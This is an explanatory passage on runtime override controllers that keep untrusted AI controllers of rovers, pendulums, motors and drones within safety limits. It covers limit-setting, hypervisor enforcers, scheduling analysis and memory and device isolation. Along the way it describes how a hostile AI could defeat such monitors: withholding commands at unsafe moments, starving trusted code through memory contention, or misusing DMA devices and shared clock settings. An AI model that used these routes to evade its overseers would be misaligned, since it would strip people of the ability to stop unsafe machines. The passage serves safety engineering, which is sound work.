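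When nobody can write equations that cover the dangerous situations, engineers can set limits on speed and distance by hand. Nesti and colleagues did this for their rover, whose wheels slipped on the corridor floor in ways that made braking hard to model. The safe domain reduces up to 300,000 laser range points to three distances, one ahead and one on each side at 45 degrees. These distances determine which of three zones the rover is in. The first zone limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second and the second to 1 metre per second. In the third, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the AI can resume.

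The team chose the values by experiment. To test the forward zones, they drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the successive limits slowed it enough to prevent a collision. In another test they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the stop command came within the laser scanner's 100-millisecond period. These tests support the limits for the floor, load and obstacles involved. Unlike a Lyapunov argument, they do not show what happens between the tested cases, and a slipperier floor would require new tests.

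The side zones are less well justified. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They reasoned that the neural network could not command more than 1 metre per second, which was slow enough to avoid a collision. But that argument relies on the neural network, which the monitor is supposed to distrust. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output, which allowed it to command 2 metres per second. The rover weaved along the corridor, and the zones repeatedly reduced its speed. It reached the end without a safety stop, but the original argument for the side zones no longer applied. A safer argument would use the highest speed the motors can produce.

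### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum in the Pisa laboratory is a Furuta pendulum, which swings freely from the end of a horizontal arm. The controller must keep the pendulum upright by turning the arm with a motor. The state consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pendulum and their speeds. A separate controller first swings the pendulum up from its hanging position, and then the neural network balances it, with a simple linear controller as the fallback. The linear controller multiplies each of the four deviations from the target by a fixed number and adds the results to get the motor command.

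There is no exact formula for the fallback's region of attraction, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it with the ellipsoid

xᵀPx < 1.

Here x is the list of four deviations and P is a fixed four-by-four table of weights. The expression multiplies every pair of deviations by the corresponding weight and adds up the results to give a single number, the "instability index". The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. An optimisation program computed the P that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The switching rule depends only on the state and what the fallback can recover from, so the designers could change the network without changing the rule.

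When the index reaches 1, the safe domain rejects the network's commands and uses the fallback. The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, a value the team chose by trial. Without this margin, the system might switch back and forth many times a second near the edge, and alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each works well alone. The region in which the network can regain control has the same shape as the full ellipsoid but is about 32% as wide in each direction, which in four dimensions gives it 1% of the volume. The large margin therefore keeps the fallback in control for longer after each intervention.

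The network is tiny, with four inputs, 128 hidden units, one output and 769 adjustable parameters in total. The team trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the better half of 50 candidate networks in each of 250 generations. A trial lasted up to 1,000 steps of 4 milliseconds and ended early if the pendulum leaned more than 20 degrees or the arm drifted more than 45 degrees. Candidates scored points for every step they survived, less a small penalty for large motor commands, and learned to recover from disturbances through random pushes during training. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network, but they chose the task because the pendulum falls quickly, which makes it a demanding test of timing.

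The main test was a hard push to the real pendulum. The network's response drove the pendulum towards instability, and the index rose to the limit. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back near the upright position, and the network then resumed control. This shows the whole sequence works on real hardware. The article illustrates one recovery and gives no success rate for repeated pushes, so it offers little evidence of how often the sequence might fail.

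The team also measured the shortest and longest times for each step over 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.789 µs | 2.387 µs |
| Reading the network's command | 1.694 µs | 3.179 µs |
| Calculating the instability index | 0.174 µs | 0.382 µs |
| Deciding which controller to use | 0.113 µs | 3.124 µs |
| Sending the state to the network's domain | 1.697 µs | 3.693 µs |
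| Full cycle, including Linux and the network | 288.579 µs | 3,975.657 µs |

The safety check itself takes almost no time, but the longest full cycle the team observed barely fits into the 4,000-microsecond period, and a longer one may be possible. A longer cycle might well make the network's command late, and the monitor would then use the fallback.

A more serious gap is that the monitor calculates the index for the pendulum's present state and does not predict the state that the network's command will produce. It tests whether the state is in the envelope, but not whether the action is in SafeAct. A bad command could therefore carry the pendulum, within one period, from just inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues say that guaranteeing stability requires a one-step prediction, and that designers of such systems should take this into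 account.

They left it out because time and computing resources were tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region of attraction, and the problem never occurred in their extensive experiments. The best reason is the ellipsoid's small size, which gives the pendulum some room to overshoot. The timing argument looks weaker because a linear prediction would need about as many multiplications as the index, which took less than 0.4 microseconds, although a prediction with a proved error bound would take more work. Another remedy is to switch at an index below 1, with enough margin to cover the worst change that one command can cause. With either remedy, engineers could try to prove what is now only a reasonable expectation.

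The team checked in simulation that the ellipsoid was not too large. They sampled states on its boundary and varied the pendulum model's parameters by 5% to allow for differences between the model and the real device. The fallback recovered from every state they tested. As they point out, sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee, because a state from which the fallback fails may lie between the sampled ones. The test also covers errors in the model's parameters better than effects that the model leaves out.

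### Random disturbances and rules with a memory

The definition of C_φ requires a list of everything that might happen in one period, which can be impossible when disturbances are random. If engineers model wind gusts with a bell curve, a gust of any strength has some probability, however small. Every action might then lead outside the fence, which leaves C_φ empty, so a useful limit has to allow some risk.

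Zhong and colleagues' Safe-visor has a "safety advisor" that supplies fallback commands and a "supervisor" that accepts or rejects the AI's commands. The designers set the limit by choosing η, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the safety rule during a run of fixed length. Zhong and colleagues prove that, if the model of the machine and its disturbances is accurate, this probability stays at or below η whatever commands the AI sends.

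Safe-visor also handles rules that depend on the past. In one example, a simulated electric motor must keep its speed between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second. But once the speed has entered the range from 1.875π to 2.125π, it must stay between 1.75π and 2.25π. A speed of 1.6π is allowed only before the motor has entered that inner range, so no condition on the present speed alone can express the rule.

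The solution is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each observation. For the motor, the automaton records whether the speed has entered the inner range. If designers treat this record as part of the motor's state, the rule becomes a condition on that state again.

Most of the calculation happens before the motor starts. A program divides the possible speeds and currents into a grid of 40 by 40 cells. It works backwards from the end of the run to find the safest command for each combination of cell, automaton state and remaining time, and the probability of breaking the rule if the safety advisor controls the motor from then on. It stores the results in a table. The real motor does not move from cell to cell, so Zhong and colleagues also establish a bound on how much the motor and the grid model can differ, and the probability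 that they stay within it at each step.

When the AI proposes a command, the supervisor applies a test in two steps:

1. **Can the grid model still follow the machine?** The supervisor looks for a command in the grid model that would keep the model and the machine within the bound. If there is none, the calculated probabilities no longer apply, so it rejects the AI's command.
2. **Is the total risk acceptable?** The supervisor estimates the probability of breaking the rule at any point in the run, assuming that the machine carries out the AI's command now and the safety advisor takes over afterwards. It accepts the command only if the estimate is no higher than η.

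For a rule like the motor's, the estimate at step k has the form

1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k) × r.

Each p is a lower bound on the probability that one earlier step kept to the rule, given the state and the command at that step. The last factor, r, is a lower bound on the probability of keeping to the rule for the rest of the run. If several grid commands match the AI's, the supervisor uses the one with the highest estimated risk.

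The supervisor has to include the earlier steps because small risks add up. Suppose η is 0.001 and the AI proposes commands that each carry a risk of 0.0001. Each command looks acceptable by itself, but over the 21,000 steps of the motor's run, the chance of at least one violation would be about 88%. If the supervisor includes the earlier steps, it would accept about ten such commands and reject the rest.

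Zhong and colleagues trained a neural network to control the motor and simulated 100,000 seven-minute runs with η set to 0.001. The network broke the rule in every run without Safe-visor and in none with it, and the supervisor accepted 84.73% of the network's commands. The test was hard for the network because its target speed was 1.78π for part of each run, just above the limit of 1.75π. In a second example, with two cars and a controller that issued random commands, the supervisor accepted only 27.27%.

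These results come from simulation on a desktop computer. The supervisor took an average of 0.38 milliseconds per decision, which is short compared with the motor's 20-millisecond period. But an override controller needs a limit on the longest decision time, which an average does not provide.

Like other grid methods, Safe-visor scales poorly. A full grid for the two-car example, which has three variables, would have a million cells and need about 149,000 gigabytes of memory. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by replacing the model with a one-variable approximation that needed 1.55 megabytes. How far a model can be reduced this way depends on the machine. Finer grids give stronger guarantees but make the supervisor slower. For the motor, going from 10 to 60 divisions per variable roughly doubled the supervisor's average time, from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds.

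*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to situations in which disturbances can come from a second player, who cannot be expected to cooperate, as well as from chance. The paper applies it to an AI-controlled quadrotor that follows a moving ground vehicle.

### Limits that are too tight or too loose

If a limit is too loose, the envelope includes states from which the fallback cannot recover, so the safety claim is false. A limit that is too tight doesn't make the claim false, but it leaves the AI in control less often, and the machine may perform little better than with the fallback alone.

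Designers are probably under pressure to loosen limits, as with the rover's side zones, even though tight limits may seem the safer choice when there is doubt. People notice unnecessary interventions every day, while a loose limit may cause no trouble until a rare emergency. Improving the model, the sensors or the fallback is a better way to reduce unnecessary interventions than loosening the limits, because each improvement can enlarge the region that is really safe. On the drone, stronger braking would allow the limit to move closer to the fence without weakening the guarantee.

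Tight limits can also be dangerous if the fallback is not safe everywhere. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, whereas a rover that stops in an empty corridor only loses time. The mistake in the car's case is that φ counts a stationary car in a fast lane as safe. Correcting φ may mean replacing "stop" with a more complicated fallback, such as driving to the hard shoulder, which is harder to verify and needs more sensor data.

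Sensor errors can have similar effects. On the rover, a stray laser reading that looks like a nearby obstacle would cause a needless stop. A reading that places a real obstacle too far away would be worse, because the monitor would let the rover continue. Nesti and colleagues saw neither error in their experiments. They recommend a separate check for faulty sensors but did not build one. Designers can allow for small errors by adding a margin to the limit, but no reasonable margin covers a sensor that has failed completely.

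### Hazards that nobody can express as a measurement

All these methods require φ to be expressed in quantities that the monitor measures. This is easy for distance to a wall, but much harder for whether a robot is about to spill an open bag of food or whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. A monitor that enforces φ perfectly can still allow harm that φ doesn't cover.

One response is to translate the rule into measurements. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, propose doing this in layers. In their example, "yield to pedestrian" means the vehicle must keep at least 0.5 metres to the side of the pedestrian, and stop before the crossing if the pedestrian is within 2 seconds of reaching it. A further layer turns the planned path into steering and braking that the vehicle can physically carry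 out. A state counts as safe only if it satisfies all the layers. They would find the edge of the envelope by training a model on simulated scenarios that engineers generate from a list of known hazards.

A monitor can check the translated rule, but the rule is narrower than the original. A vehicle might keep 0.5 metres away and still frighten a pedestrian into stepping back into traffic. The monitor must also recognise the pedestrian and predict when they will arrive, which probably requires another neural network. Scenarios based on a list of hazards are also unlikely to reveal hazards missing from the list. Odinokov and Yavorskiy have not yet validated the framework and are working on a proof of concept in simulation.

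Another response is to learn the hazard from examples. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person labels a robot's observations as safe or unsafe. A program uses the labels to learn a margin function, which scores each new observation, and a low enough score means the robot has failed. A form of reachability analysis based on reinforcement learning then computes how to avoid such failures. The override controller can then handle hazards that have no formula, and it is not tied to any one task or AI controller.

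The drawback is that the definition of safety depends on the examples the labellers happened to see, and on a trained model that is as hard to verify as the AI. One compromise is to use two sets of limits. The verified monitor would enforce the conditions that engineers can write down, such as maximum speed and distance, and a learned monitor could restrict the AI further but never approve a command that the verified one rejects. A mistake in the learned monitor could cause an unnecessary intervention or a missed hazard, but it could not weaken the verified limits.

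Sometimes a crude measurement is enough. An override controller can limit a robot arm's speed and force whenever anything is within reach, even if it cannot detect whether the arm is about to hurt someone. Such a limit will often be tighter than necessary, and it works only when the harm has a physical cause that sensors can detect. An equivalent is harder to find for an AI that acts through software, because the same command may be harmless or disastrous depending on its purpose.

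## Making the intervention certain and on time

A well-placed limit protects the machine only if a safe command reaches the motors in every period. The AI can prevent that by sending nothing, which breaks no limit. The mixed-trust design that de Niz and colleagues built for the drone therefore has separate rules for received and missing commands.

### The two rules

The logical enforcer checks commands that arrive. When the AI proposes action α in state s, the enforcer compares it with μ(s), a set of permitted actions. The designers choose the actions in μ(s) from SafeAct(s), the set of actions certain to leave the machine in an enforceable state.

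- If α is in μ(s), the enforcer passes it on.
- If α is not in μ(s), the enforcer picks an action that is, and sends that instead.

The set μ(s) must never be empty, because the enforcer would then have no action to send. Designers who use a stricter test than SafeAct(s) therefore have to show that at least one action passes it in every enforceable state.

The temporal enforcer deals with silence. It has a time limit, E, measured from the start of the period, and one fixed action, α_T.

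- If an approved action has arrived by time E, that action stands.
- If none has arrived, the temporal enforcer issues α_T.

For the drone, α_T is "hover", and E must be somewhat less than 50 milliseconds because "hover" has to reach the autopilot before the period ends.

De Niz and colleagues list five conditions that the software must meet for these rules to keep the machine safe:

1. Each task produces an output in every period.
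2. It produces only one output per period.
3. That output comes from one of the two enforcers.
4. An output that the logical enforcer approved was computed from sensor readings taken in the same period.
5. The temporal enforcer starts at time E and finishes before the period ends.

In an extended version of the paper, de Niz and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. The proof assumes an intruder who can alter code and data, and can delay, block, add or multiply commands. It is short, and much of it spells out definitions. For example, it rules out two outputs in one period because the model defines the effect of only one action per period. Engineers can use the conditions as a checklist for an implementation, but they still have to show that their code meets each one.

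### Replacing an action or changing the controller

Under these rules, each intervention overrides only one of the AI's commands, and the AI can issue another in the next period. A Simplex system instead switches to a second controller, which stays in charge until some further condition is met.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery vehicle that works by handover. Its monitor triggers an emergency stop if the laser scanners detect an obstacle too close or the camera image is not sharp enough. Only a human safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can then release the brake. The paper also summarises Certified Control, a variation on Simplex that checks single actions. The main controller has to attach a certificate to each action with evidence that the action is safe, and the monitor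 blocks or replaces any action whose certificate fails the check. This could make the monitor simpler, since it has to check an argument for safety but not find one.

Replacing single actions interferes less with the AI's work. It also needs no rule for giving control back, which the Pisa team had to find by trial for their pendulum. But it doesn't keep track of earlier rejections. If the AI keeps steering at the fence, its command will be rejected up to 20 times a second, and the drone may hover safely but uselessly at its limit until the battery runs out. Designers can deal with this by counting rejections and, when there are too many, handing over control permanently or calling a person.

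Handover suits recoveries that take many periods. Pulling a car over takes several seconds, and an AI that regained control every 50 milliseconds might keep interrupting the manoeuvre so that the car never reached the side of the road.

If the drone's guest fails permanently, control passes to the temporal enforcer, which then issues α_T in every period and so acts as a very simple second controller. De Niz and colleagues describe the trusted code in the hypervisor as somewhat analogous to the simple controller in Simplex.

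### A fallback that is safe in every state

The temporal enforcer doesn't read the machine's state, so its fallback, α_T, must be safe in every enforceable state. Nobody can predict where the drone will be when the guest crashes, and if the fallback failed in even a few states, a hostile AI could wait for one of them and then stop sending commands.

The same condition covers long failures. If α_T keeps the machine in an enforceable state whenever it starts in one, the machine stays safe in each period that follows. Three machines, with illustrative figures, show how demanding this condition is.

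A hovering drone nearly meets the condition. The hypervisor can send the same "hover" command whatever the drone's state, but only because a trusted autopilot below it reads the sensors and continuously adjusts the motors to hold the drone still. Hovering also drains the battery, so if the state includes the remaining charge, no drone can hover safely forever. The hypervisor would need to send a different command, such as "land", after a set time, and landing is safe only if the ground is clear everywhere inside the fence.

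**A fixed-wing aircraft** cannot stop in the air, so the nearest equivalent to hovering is to fly in a circle. At speed v and bank angle θ, the radius of the circle is

v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, that is about 71 metres. Suppose the fallback is always a left turn. An aircraft flying alongside a fence on its left then needs the full width of the circle, about 141 metres, between itself and the fence. The envelope has to shrink by that much. A fallback that reads the aircraft's position and turns away from the fence needs at most 71 metres beside a single straight fence, because the worst case is now flying straight at it.

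An aircraft holding a fixed bank angle also drifts with the wind. Each circle takes about 22 seconds, so a wind of 5 metres per second carries the aircraft about 110 metres per circle. If the failure lasts long enough, the aircraft will cross the fence however far away it started. A trusted autopilot that can circle a fixed point on the ground prevents this drift, but it needs to read the aircraft's position to do so.

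**A car in fast traffic** has no suitable fixed action. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If it kept its wheels straight on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it would end up more than 5 metres to the side, well outside its lane. Holding the steering angle works only until the bend changes. Even if the car stays in its lane while braking, it may be hit from behind.

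When no single action works in every situation, designers can restrict the envelope until one does. The vehicle that Aniculaesei and colleagues tested was meant for parcel delivery, where an emergency stop is usually acceptable. Its monitor calculates a danger zone around the vehicle from the current speed and steering angle, so when it intervenes depends on the vehicle's state, but the action is always the same.

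Otherwise the fallback has to read the state. Aniculaesei and colleagues point out that from level 4 up on the standard driving automation scale, the system itself must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state, for example by pulling over. That requires trusted perception to find the edge of the road and avoid other vehicles.

Preparing the fallback in advance might help. In *Toward Precomputation in Real-Time Mixed-Trust Scheduling* (2020), de Niz, Andersson and colleagues proposed doing this when the trusted code does not need to intervene. The trusted code could plan an escape route, or confirm that no obstacle is near, so gentle braking would be enough. The designers set the number of preparatory runs, I, that the improved fallback requires. If the trusted code has completed fewer than I runs, it uses the ordinary fallback.

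Safety therefore doesn't depend on the preparation, so the ordinary fallback must still be safe in every situation. Precomputation can make a delivery van's stops gentler, but a car on a motorway has no single action that is always safe, and precomputation doesn't provide one. The 2020 paper is a short work-in-progress report that covers the timing analysis and includes no experiments.

### Timing the AI cannot disturb

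The drone's software follows the principle that trusted code never depends on untrusted code. De Niz and colleagues call a violation of this principle "dependency inversion" and use several mechanisms to avoid it.

The hypervisor gets control first at power-on. It starts its hypertasks, which are the trusted parts of each periodic job, from a table in its own storage, and the guest starts the corresponding guest tasks from a separate table. The fallback code will therefore run on schedule even if the guest's operating system never finishes booting. Both sides must use the same start time for each period, so the guest requests the next one from the hypervisor, which doesn't need timing information from the guest.

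When a task starts, the hypervisor sets its own hardware timer, which the guest cannot access, to go off at time E in each period. Code in the guest cannot cancel or postpone it, even if an attacker wrote that code to do so.

The logical enforcer sends a completion signal along with each approved command. If no signal has come when the timer goes off, the hypervisor runs the hypertask. A train's dead-man's handle works similarly, applying the brakes when the driver lets go. The guest can fail in too many ways for the hypervisor to detect each one, but it doesn't have to distinguish between a crash, an endless loop and an attack that blocks the logical enforcer, because all of them stop the signal.

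The guest sends the command and the signal in a single call. If it sent the signal first and crashed before sending the command, the hypervisor would wrongly stay idle. If it sent the command first and crashed before sending the signal, the autopilot would get two commands in one period.

When a guest task uses up its time budget, the guest's scheduler could abort the job, but De Niz and colleagues chose to suspend it and let it continue in the next period. The job might then send a command based on old sensor readings after the hypervisor has already told the drone to hover. The protected code in the guest's kernel prevents this by discarding any command that comes after E. Engineers can verify this code and the logical enforcer more easily because the first checks only the time and the second checks only the content.

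The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Besides the memory isolation, members of the group had earlier formally verified the code of a temporal enforcer. But de Niz and colleagues assume that somebody has shown that the code for the logical enforcer and for discarding late commands is correct.

They also set no limit on how long a hypertask may run, because hypertasks are trusted. But each hypertask runs to the end without interruption, so one that took longer than expected would delay all the others. The safety claim therefore depends on the estimate of each hypertask's longest running time. For the drone, this estimate should include the time spent in the hypervisor's serial driver, which sends "hover" to the autopilot and which de Niz and colleagues describe as slow.

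### A worked schedule

A timer that goes off at E is useful only if E leaves enough time for the fallback. When several tasks share a processor core, each fallback may have to wait for another, and de Niz and colleagues provide equations for the worst case. Here is an example with two tasks and illustrative times:

| | Period and deadline | Longest run of the guest task | Longest run of the hypertask |
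|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50 ms | 15 ms | 2 ms |
| Task 2 | 100 ms | 30 ms | 3 ms |

Task 1 has priority over task 2, and every hypertask has priority over every guest task. A more urgent task can interrupt a guest task, but nothing can interrupt a hypertask.

**How long can each hypertask take to finish?** For a hypertask that runs once in a busy stretch, as both do here, the longest wait before it starts is the smallest w that satisfies

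w = B + Σ (⌊w/Tⱼ⌋ + 1) × Hⱼ.

B is the running time of the longest lower-priority hypertask, which may have just started and cannot be interrupted. The sum covers the higher-priority hypertasks. Hⱼ is the running time of one such hypertask, Tⱼ is its period, and the bracket gives the number of times it can run first, with ⌊ ⌋ meaning "round down". The unknown w appears on both sides because more higher-priority hypertasks can arrive during a longer wait. A program solves the equation by starting with a small value of w and recalculating until the result stops changing.

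Task 1's hypertask runs for 2 milliseconds and task 2's runs for 3. Even if one has to wait for the other, both finish within 5 milliseconds.

The timer must go off at time E, which is the deadline minus the hypertask's longest response time. E is 45 milliseconds for task 1 and 95 milliseconds for task 2.

Task 2's hypertask can delay task 1's guest task by 3 milliseconds, so task 1's guest task may take 3 + 15 = 18 milliseconds. Task 2's guest task may have to wait for task 1's guest task and hypertask, so it may take 15 + 2 + 30 = 47 milliseconds. The equations also cover the case in which a task's own hypertask from the previous period runs first, but this gives only 15 and 45 milliseconds, so 18 and 47 remain the worst cases. Both are below E, so in every period each task will either deliver an approved command on time or get its fallback on time.

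Now suppose that engineers add more checks to task 2's hypertask and leave everything else unchanged:

| Task 2's hypertask | E for task 1 | Task 1's guest task needs | E for task 2 | Task 2's guest task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 45 ms | 18 ms | 95 ms | 47 ms |
| 10 ms | 38 ms | 25 ms | 88 ms | 62 ms |
| 16 ms | 32 ms | 31 ms | 82 ms | 62 ms |
| 17 ms | 31 ms | 32 ms | 81 ms | 62 ms |

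At 17 milliseconds the analysis fails, even though the two tasks together use at most 81% of the processor. The task that fails is task 1, which is unchanged. Each extra millisecond in task 2's hypertask reduces task 1's margin by two milliseconds. It can delay task 1's hypertask, so the timer has to go off a millisecond earlier, and it can delay task 1's guest task, which then finishes a millisecond later. De Niz and colleagues call this double accounting and note that it has no equivalent in the classic analysis of tasks with fixed priorities.

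In some systems, choosing E differently can help, because the timing of one task's hypertask affects the others. The extended version of the 2019 paper includes an algorithm that finds a workable set of values if one exists. It would not help here, because Task 1's guest task needs at least 32 milliseconds and the fallback must start by 31 milliseconds.

The machine stays safe despite this failure because both fallbacks still finish on time, and they would until task 2's hypertask took more than 48 milliseconds. The system only loses the guarantee that a correct AI can always deliver its command in time. A designer can accept some unnecessary interventions, but not a late fallback. De Niz and colleagues (2020) explain that the guest's timing is there so that a car makes progress along the road and does not brake constantly. In slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2020), the guest's scheduler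 likewise guarantees timing only when there are no failures.

### How often the schedule works out

De Niz and colleagues ran the analysis on 100,000 random task sets for each data point. Each set had ten tasks that together used 80% of the processor, except when they varied those numbers. A tenth of each task's running time was in its hypertask, and the longest possible period was 100 times the shortest.

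The proportion of task sets that passed began to fall when the tasks used more than about 20% of the processor. It also fell as the number of tasks grew, reaching zero at about 115 tasks. As the range of periods widened, the proportion fell, recovered and then fell again. De Niz and colleagues attribute the first drop to a familiar effect in ordinary scheduling that is worst when one task's period is about 1.4 times another's.

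Most of the other failures occur because a guest task with a short period has to wait for all the other tasks' hypertasks. Under the default settings, each task uses 8% of the processor and its hypertask uses 0.8%. If a task has a period of 100,000 time units, its hypertask runs for 800 of them without interruption. That leaves a task with a period of 1,000 units at most 200, and one such pair is enough to make the set fail.

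A hypertask that uses little processor time on average can still cause serious delays. Suppose a designer adds a check to the drone's hypervisor that runs every five seconds and takes 40 milliseconds. It needs less than 1% of the processor's time, but it could take up most of one of the drone's 50-millisecond periods. Designers should break slow checks like this into short pieces or run them outside the hypervisor.

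The results are for random tasks, not real machines. A set of tasks that fails the analysis might still meet its deadlines in practice, because the equations assume the worst case throughout. The results also provide little evidence about a design like the drone's, which has one main task and a fallback of a few lines of code.

### What happened when the guest failed

De Niz and colleagues also recorded what happened when guest tasks failed on a Raspberry Pi. In one run, a guest task tried to use more than its budget of about 20 milliseconds. It started at 200.5 milliseconds on the recorded timeline, and the guest's scheduler suspended it at 220.5. The hypertask ran from 280.6 to 288.8, before the task's next period began at 300.5.

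The guest's scheduler had stopped the task 60 milliseconds before the fallback ran. The hypervisor could have responded faster only by relying on information from the guest. It waited instead for its own timer, which would have gone off at the same moment if the scheduler itself had failed.

In a later period of the same recording, the other task's hypertask interrupted this guest task for about 8 milliseconds. The guest's scheduler cannot detect such interruptions and would otherwise have counted the interruption against the guest task's budget. The hypervisor therefore logs when hypertasks run, and the scheduler uses the log to correct the budget. The guest task got nearly all of its 20 milliseconds.

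These mechanisms take little time. The slowest operation de Niz and colleagues measured, suspending a task that had used up its budget, took 26 microseconds on average and 43 at most, less than 0.1% of the drone's period. They consider the overhead reasonable for tasks with periods of tens of milliseconds or more.

The kernel-crash test was harsher because it stopped the guest permanently. Neither of the two tasks needed its 10-millisecond hypertask until a third task, with the lowest priority, called the kernel's panic function. From then until the recording ended, the hypertasks ran six times for the task with a one-second period and twice for the task with a two-second period.

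The faster task's last normal job started at 3.17 seconds, and its first hypertask, the fallback, ran at 5.15 seconds, almost two periods later. For the slower task, these times were 4.08 and 8.06 seconds. De Niz and colleagues expected this delay because the guest task had done its work at the beginning of one period and the hypertask runs at the end of the next. There was still one output in every period.

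The gap affects the limits, however, because SafeAct(s) is defined by where an action can take the machine in one period, and here the last approved command stayed in force for nearly two. The drone's stopping distance therefore has to allow for a delay of 0.1 seconds, not 0.05. A logical enforcer that checked only one period ahead could approve a command that was safe for 0.05 seconds but not for 0.1.

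Designers can account for the longer gap in the prediction, which moves the limit further inside the fence. Or the hypervisor could hold each approved command and release it at a fixed point in the period, so that commands always take effect exactly one period apart. The AI's commands would then be older when they reached the motors, which might make the machine harder to control.

The drone test was a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real mission and flight computers controlled a simulated drone. The team adapted a standard drone software library so that every velocity command went through the hypervisor's serial driver and carried its completion signal. The late-command check and the hypertasks kept the drone from failing after both temporary and permanent failures.

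This kind of test is good evidence about timing because it uses the real computers and software. It is weaker evidence about flight, because a simulated drone is subject only to the wind, vibration and sensor errors that somebody has programmed. De Niz and colleagues also do not report how many failures they tried or how close the drone came to its limits.

The project's web page, *mixed trust*, has two later videos from 2021. In one, a drone drops and the trusted code recovers it before it crashes. In the other, a drone keeps hovering after the guest's kernel crashes. Two recordings are too few to show how reliable this behaviour is.

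### Other schedulers and more than one core

The analysis and the 2020 extension both apply to a single core. With a second core, one hypertask might not have to wait for another, which would remove the double accounting. But the equations have no term for the delays that cores cause each other through the shared cache and memory.

Putting the monitor in its own virtual machine requires a different analysis, which depends on how the hypervisor divides up the processor. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) matches common scheduling methods to suitable analyses. Under static partitioning, where each virtual machine has its own cores, engineers can analyse each guest as if it ran directly on the hardware, once they have lengthened their estimates of its running times to allow for the shared cache and memory.

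If virtual machines share a core, the scheduler must guarantee the monitor processor time. RTDS, a real-time scheduler for the Xen hypervisor, gives each virtual machine a budget of Q milliseconds in every period of P milliseconds. The analysis must allow for the start of that time to vary by P − Q, so the turn of a monitor with 2 milliseconds in every 10 could shift by up to 8 milliseconds. The drone could probably tolerate that, but the Pisa pendulum, which needs a command every 4 milliseconds, could not.

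Xen's Credit and Credit2 schedulers are unsuitable for the monitor. They divide processor time in proportion to weights and ignore deadlines, so according to the survey they provide no real-time guarantees. On a busy machine, a monitor under one of these schedulers could act too late even if it were protected from tampering.

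## Restricting processor time, memory and devices

An override controller's ability to guarantee that it will intervene in time depends on estimates of how long its trusted code takes to run. An AI can make those estimates wrong, without altering the code or sending a forbidden command, by using memory so heavily that the trusted code is delayed waiting for data. Override controllers therefore need to limit the resources the AI's guest can use as well as check its actions.

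Such limits also prevent harms that no rule covers. If the drone's guest has no access to a radio, it cannot broadcast its video, even if the logical enforcer has no rule about privacy. But the limits rule out useful actions along with harmful ones, and most of them slow the AI down even when it behaves well.

### Processor cores and time budgets

Static partitioning keeps the AI off the monitor's cores. If the two must share a core, several safety standards, including those for cars and aircraft, suggest fixed time slots in a repeating cycle, according to Cinque and colleagues. The AI's slot then stays the same length however much work it has, but the processor may sit idle when the software assigned to a slot has nothing to run.

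The monitor depends on the hypervisor's timer for protection, because an intruder who controls the kernel of the drone's guest can ignore the time budgets inside that guest.

Designers can easily overlook processors other than the chip's main cores. The chip that runs the Pisa pendulum has four main cores, two small Cortex-R5 cores and a block of programmable logic (Nesti and colleagues). Software on the small cores does not go through the main cores' address tables, so it needs separate restrictions. *The Omnivisor* (Ottaviano, Ciraolo and colleagues, 2024) extends static partitioning to these other kinds of core. Without such an extension, designers should switch the extra cores off or give them to the trusted side before the AI starts.

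### Memory

The hardware translates every memory address in a guest twice. Suppose a program in the guest reads address 5,000. The guest kernel's table turns this into what the guest treats as a physical address, say 905,000. The hypervisor's table, which the guest cannot edit, then turns 905,000 into the real location. If this second table has no entry for an address, the processor blocks the access and hands control to the hypervisor. Designers protect the monitor's memory by leaving it out of the second table, so no address the guest can produce leads there.

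The second translation takes time. In the worst case it quadruples the number of memory reads needed to look up an address, but processors store recent translations, and large pages (blocks of memory with a single table entry) reduce the number of lookups. Martins and Pinto ran benchmarks in a single virtual machine and found a slowdown of less than 1% with Jailhouse, Xen and Bao, which use 2-megabyte pages. The slowdown reached 7% with seL4, mostly because the software that manages its virtual machines did not support pages of that size.

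### Devices that write to memory themselves

A network adapter or camera controller can often copy data straight into memory without going through the processor's address tables, a method called direct memory access. A guest that controls such a device could use it to overwrite the monitor's code.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) closes this route by restricting each device to a table of permitted addresses. On a board without one, the trusted side must operate all such devices on the AI's behalf, which adds their drivers to the trusted computing base.

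An IOMMU limits where a device can write but not how much it can write. None of the four hypervisors that Martins and Pinto studied regulated device traffic, so a busy network adapter could still slow the monitor's access to memory.

Martins and Pinto also point out that the clock, reset and power settings for several devices may lie in the same page of memory, so a hypervisor cannot give a guest one device's settings without the others. A guest that could adjust its own camera's clock might then be able to reset the monitor's position sensor. They recommend that the hypervisor itself handle guests' requests to change these settings, although this puts more drivers in the most privileged code.

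### Why separate cores still affect each other's timing

When one core writes a lot of data, it pushes other cores' data out of the cache they share. Those cores must then fetch the data from main memory, where they have to queue behind the first core's traffic.

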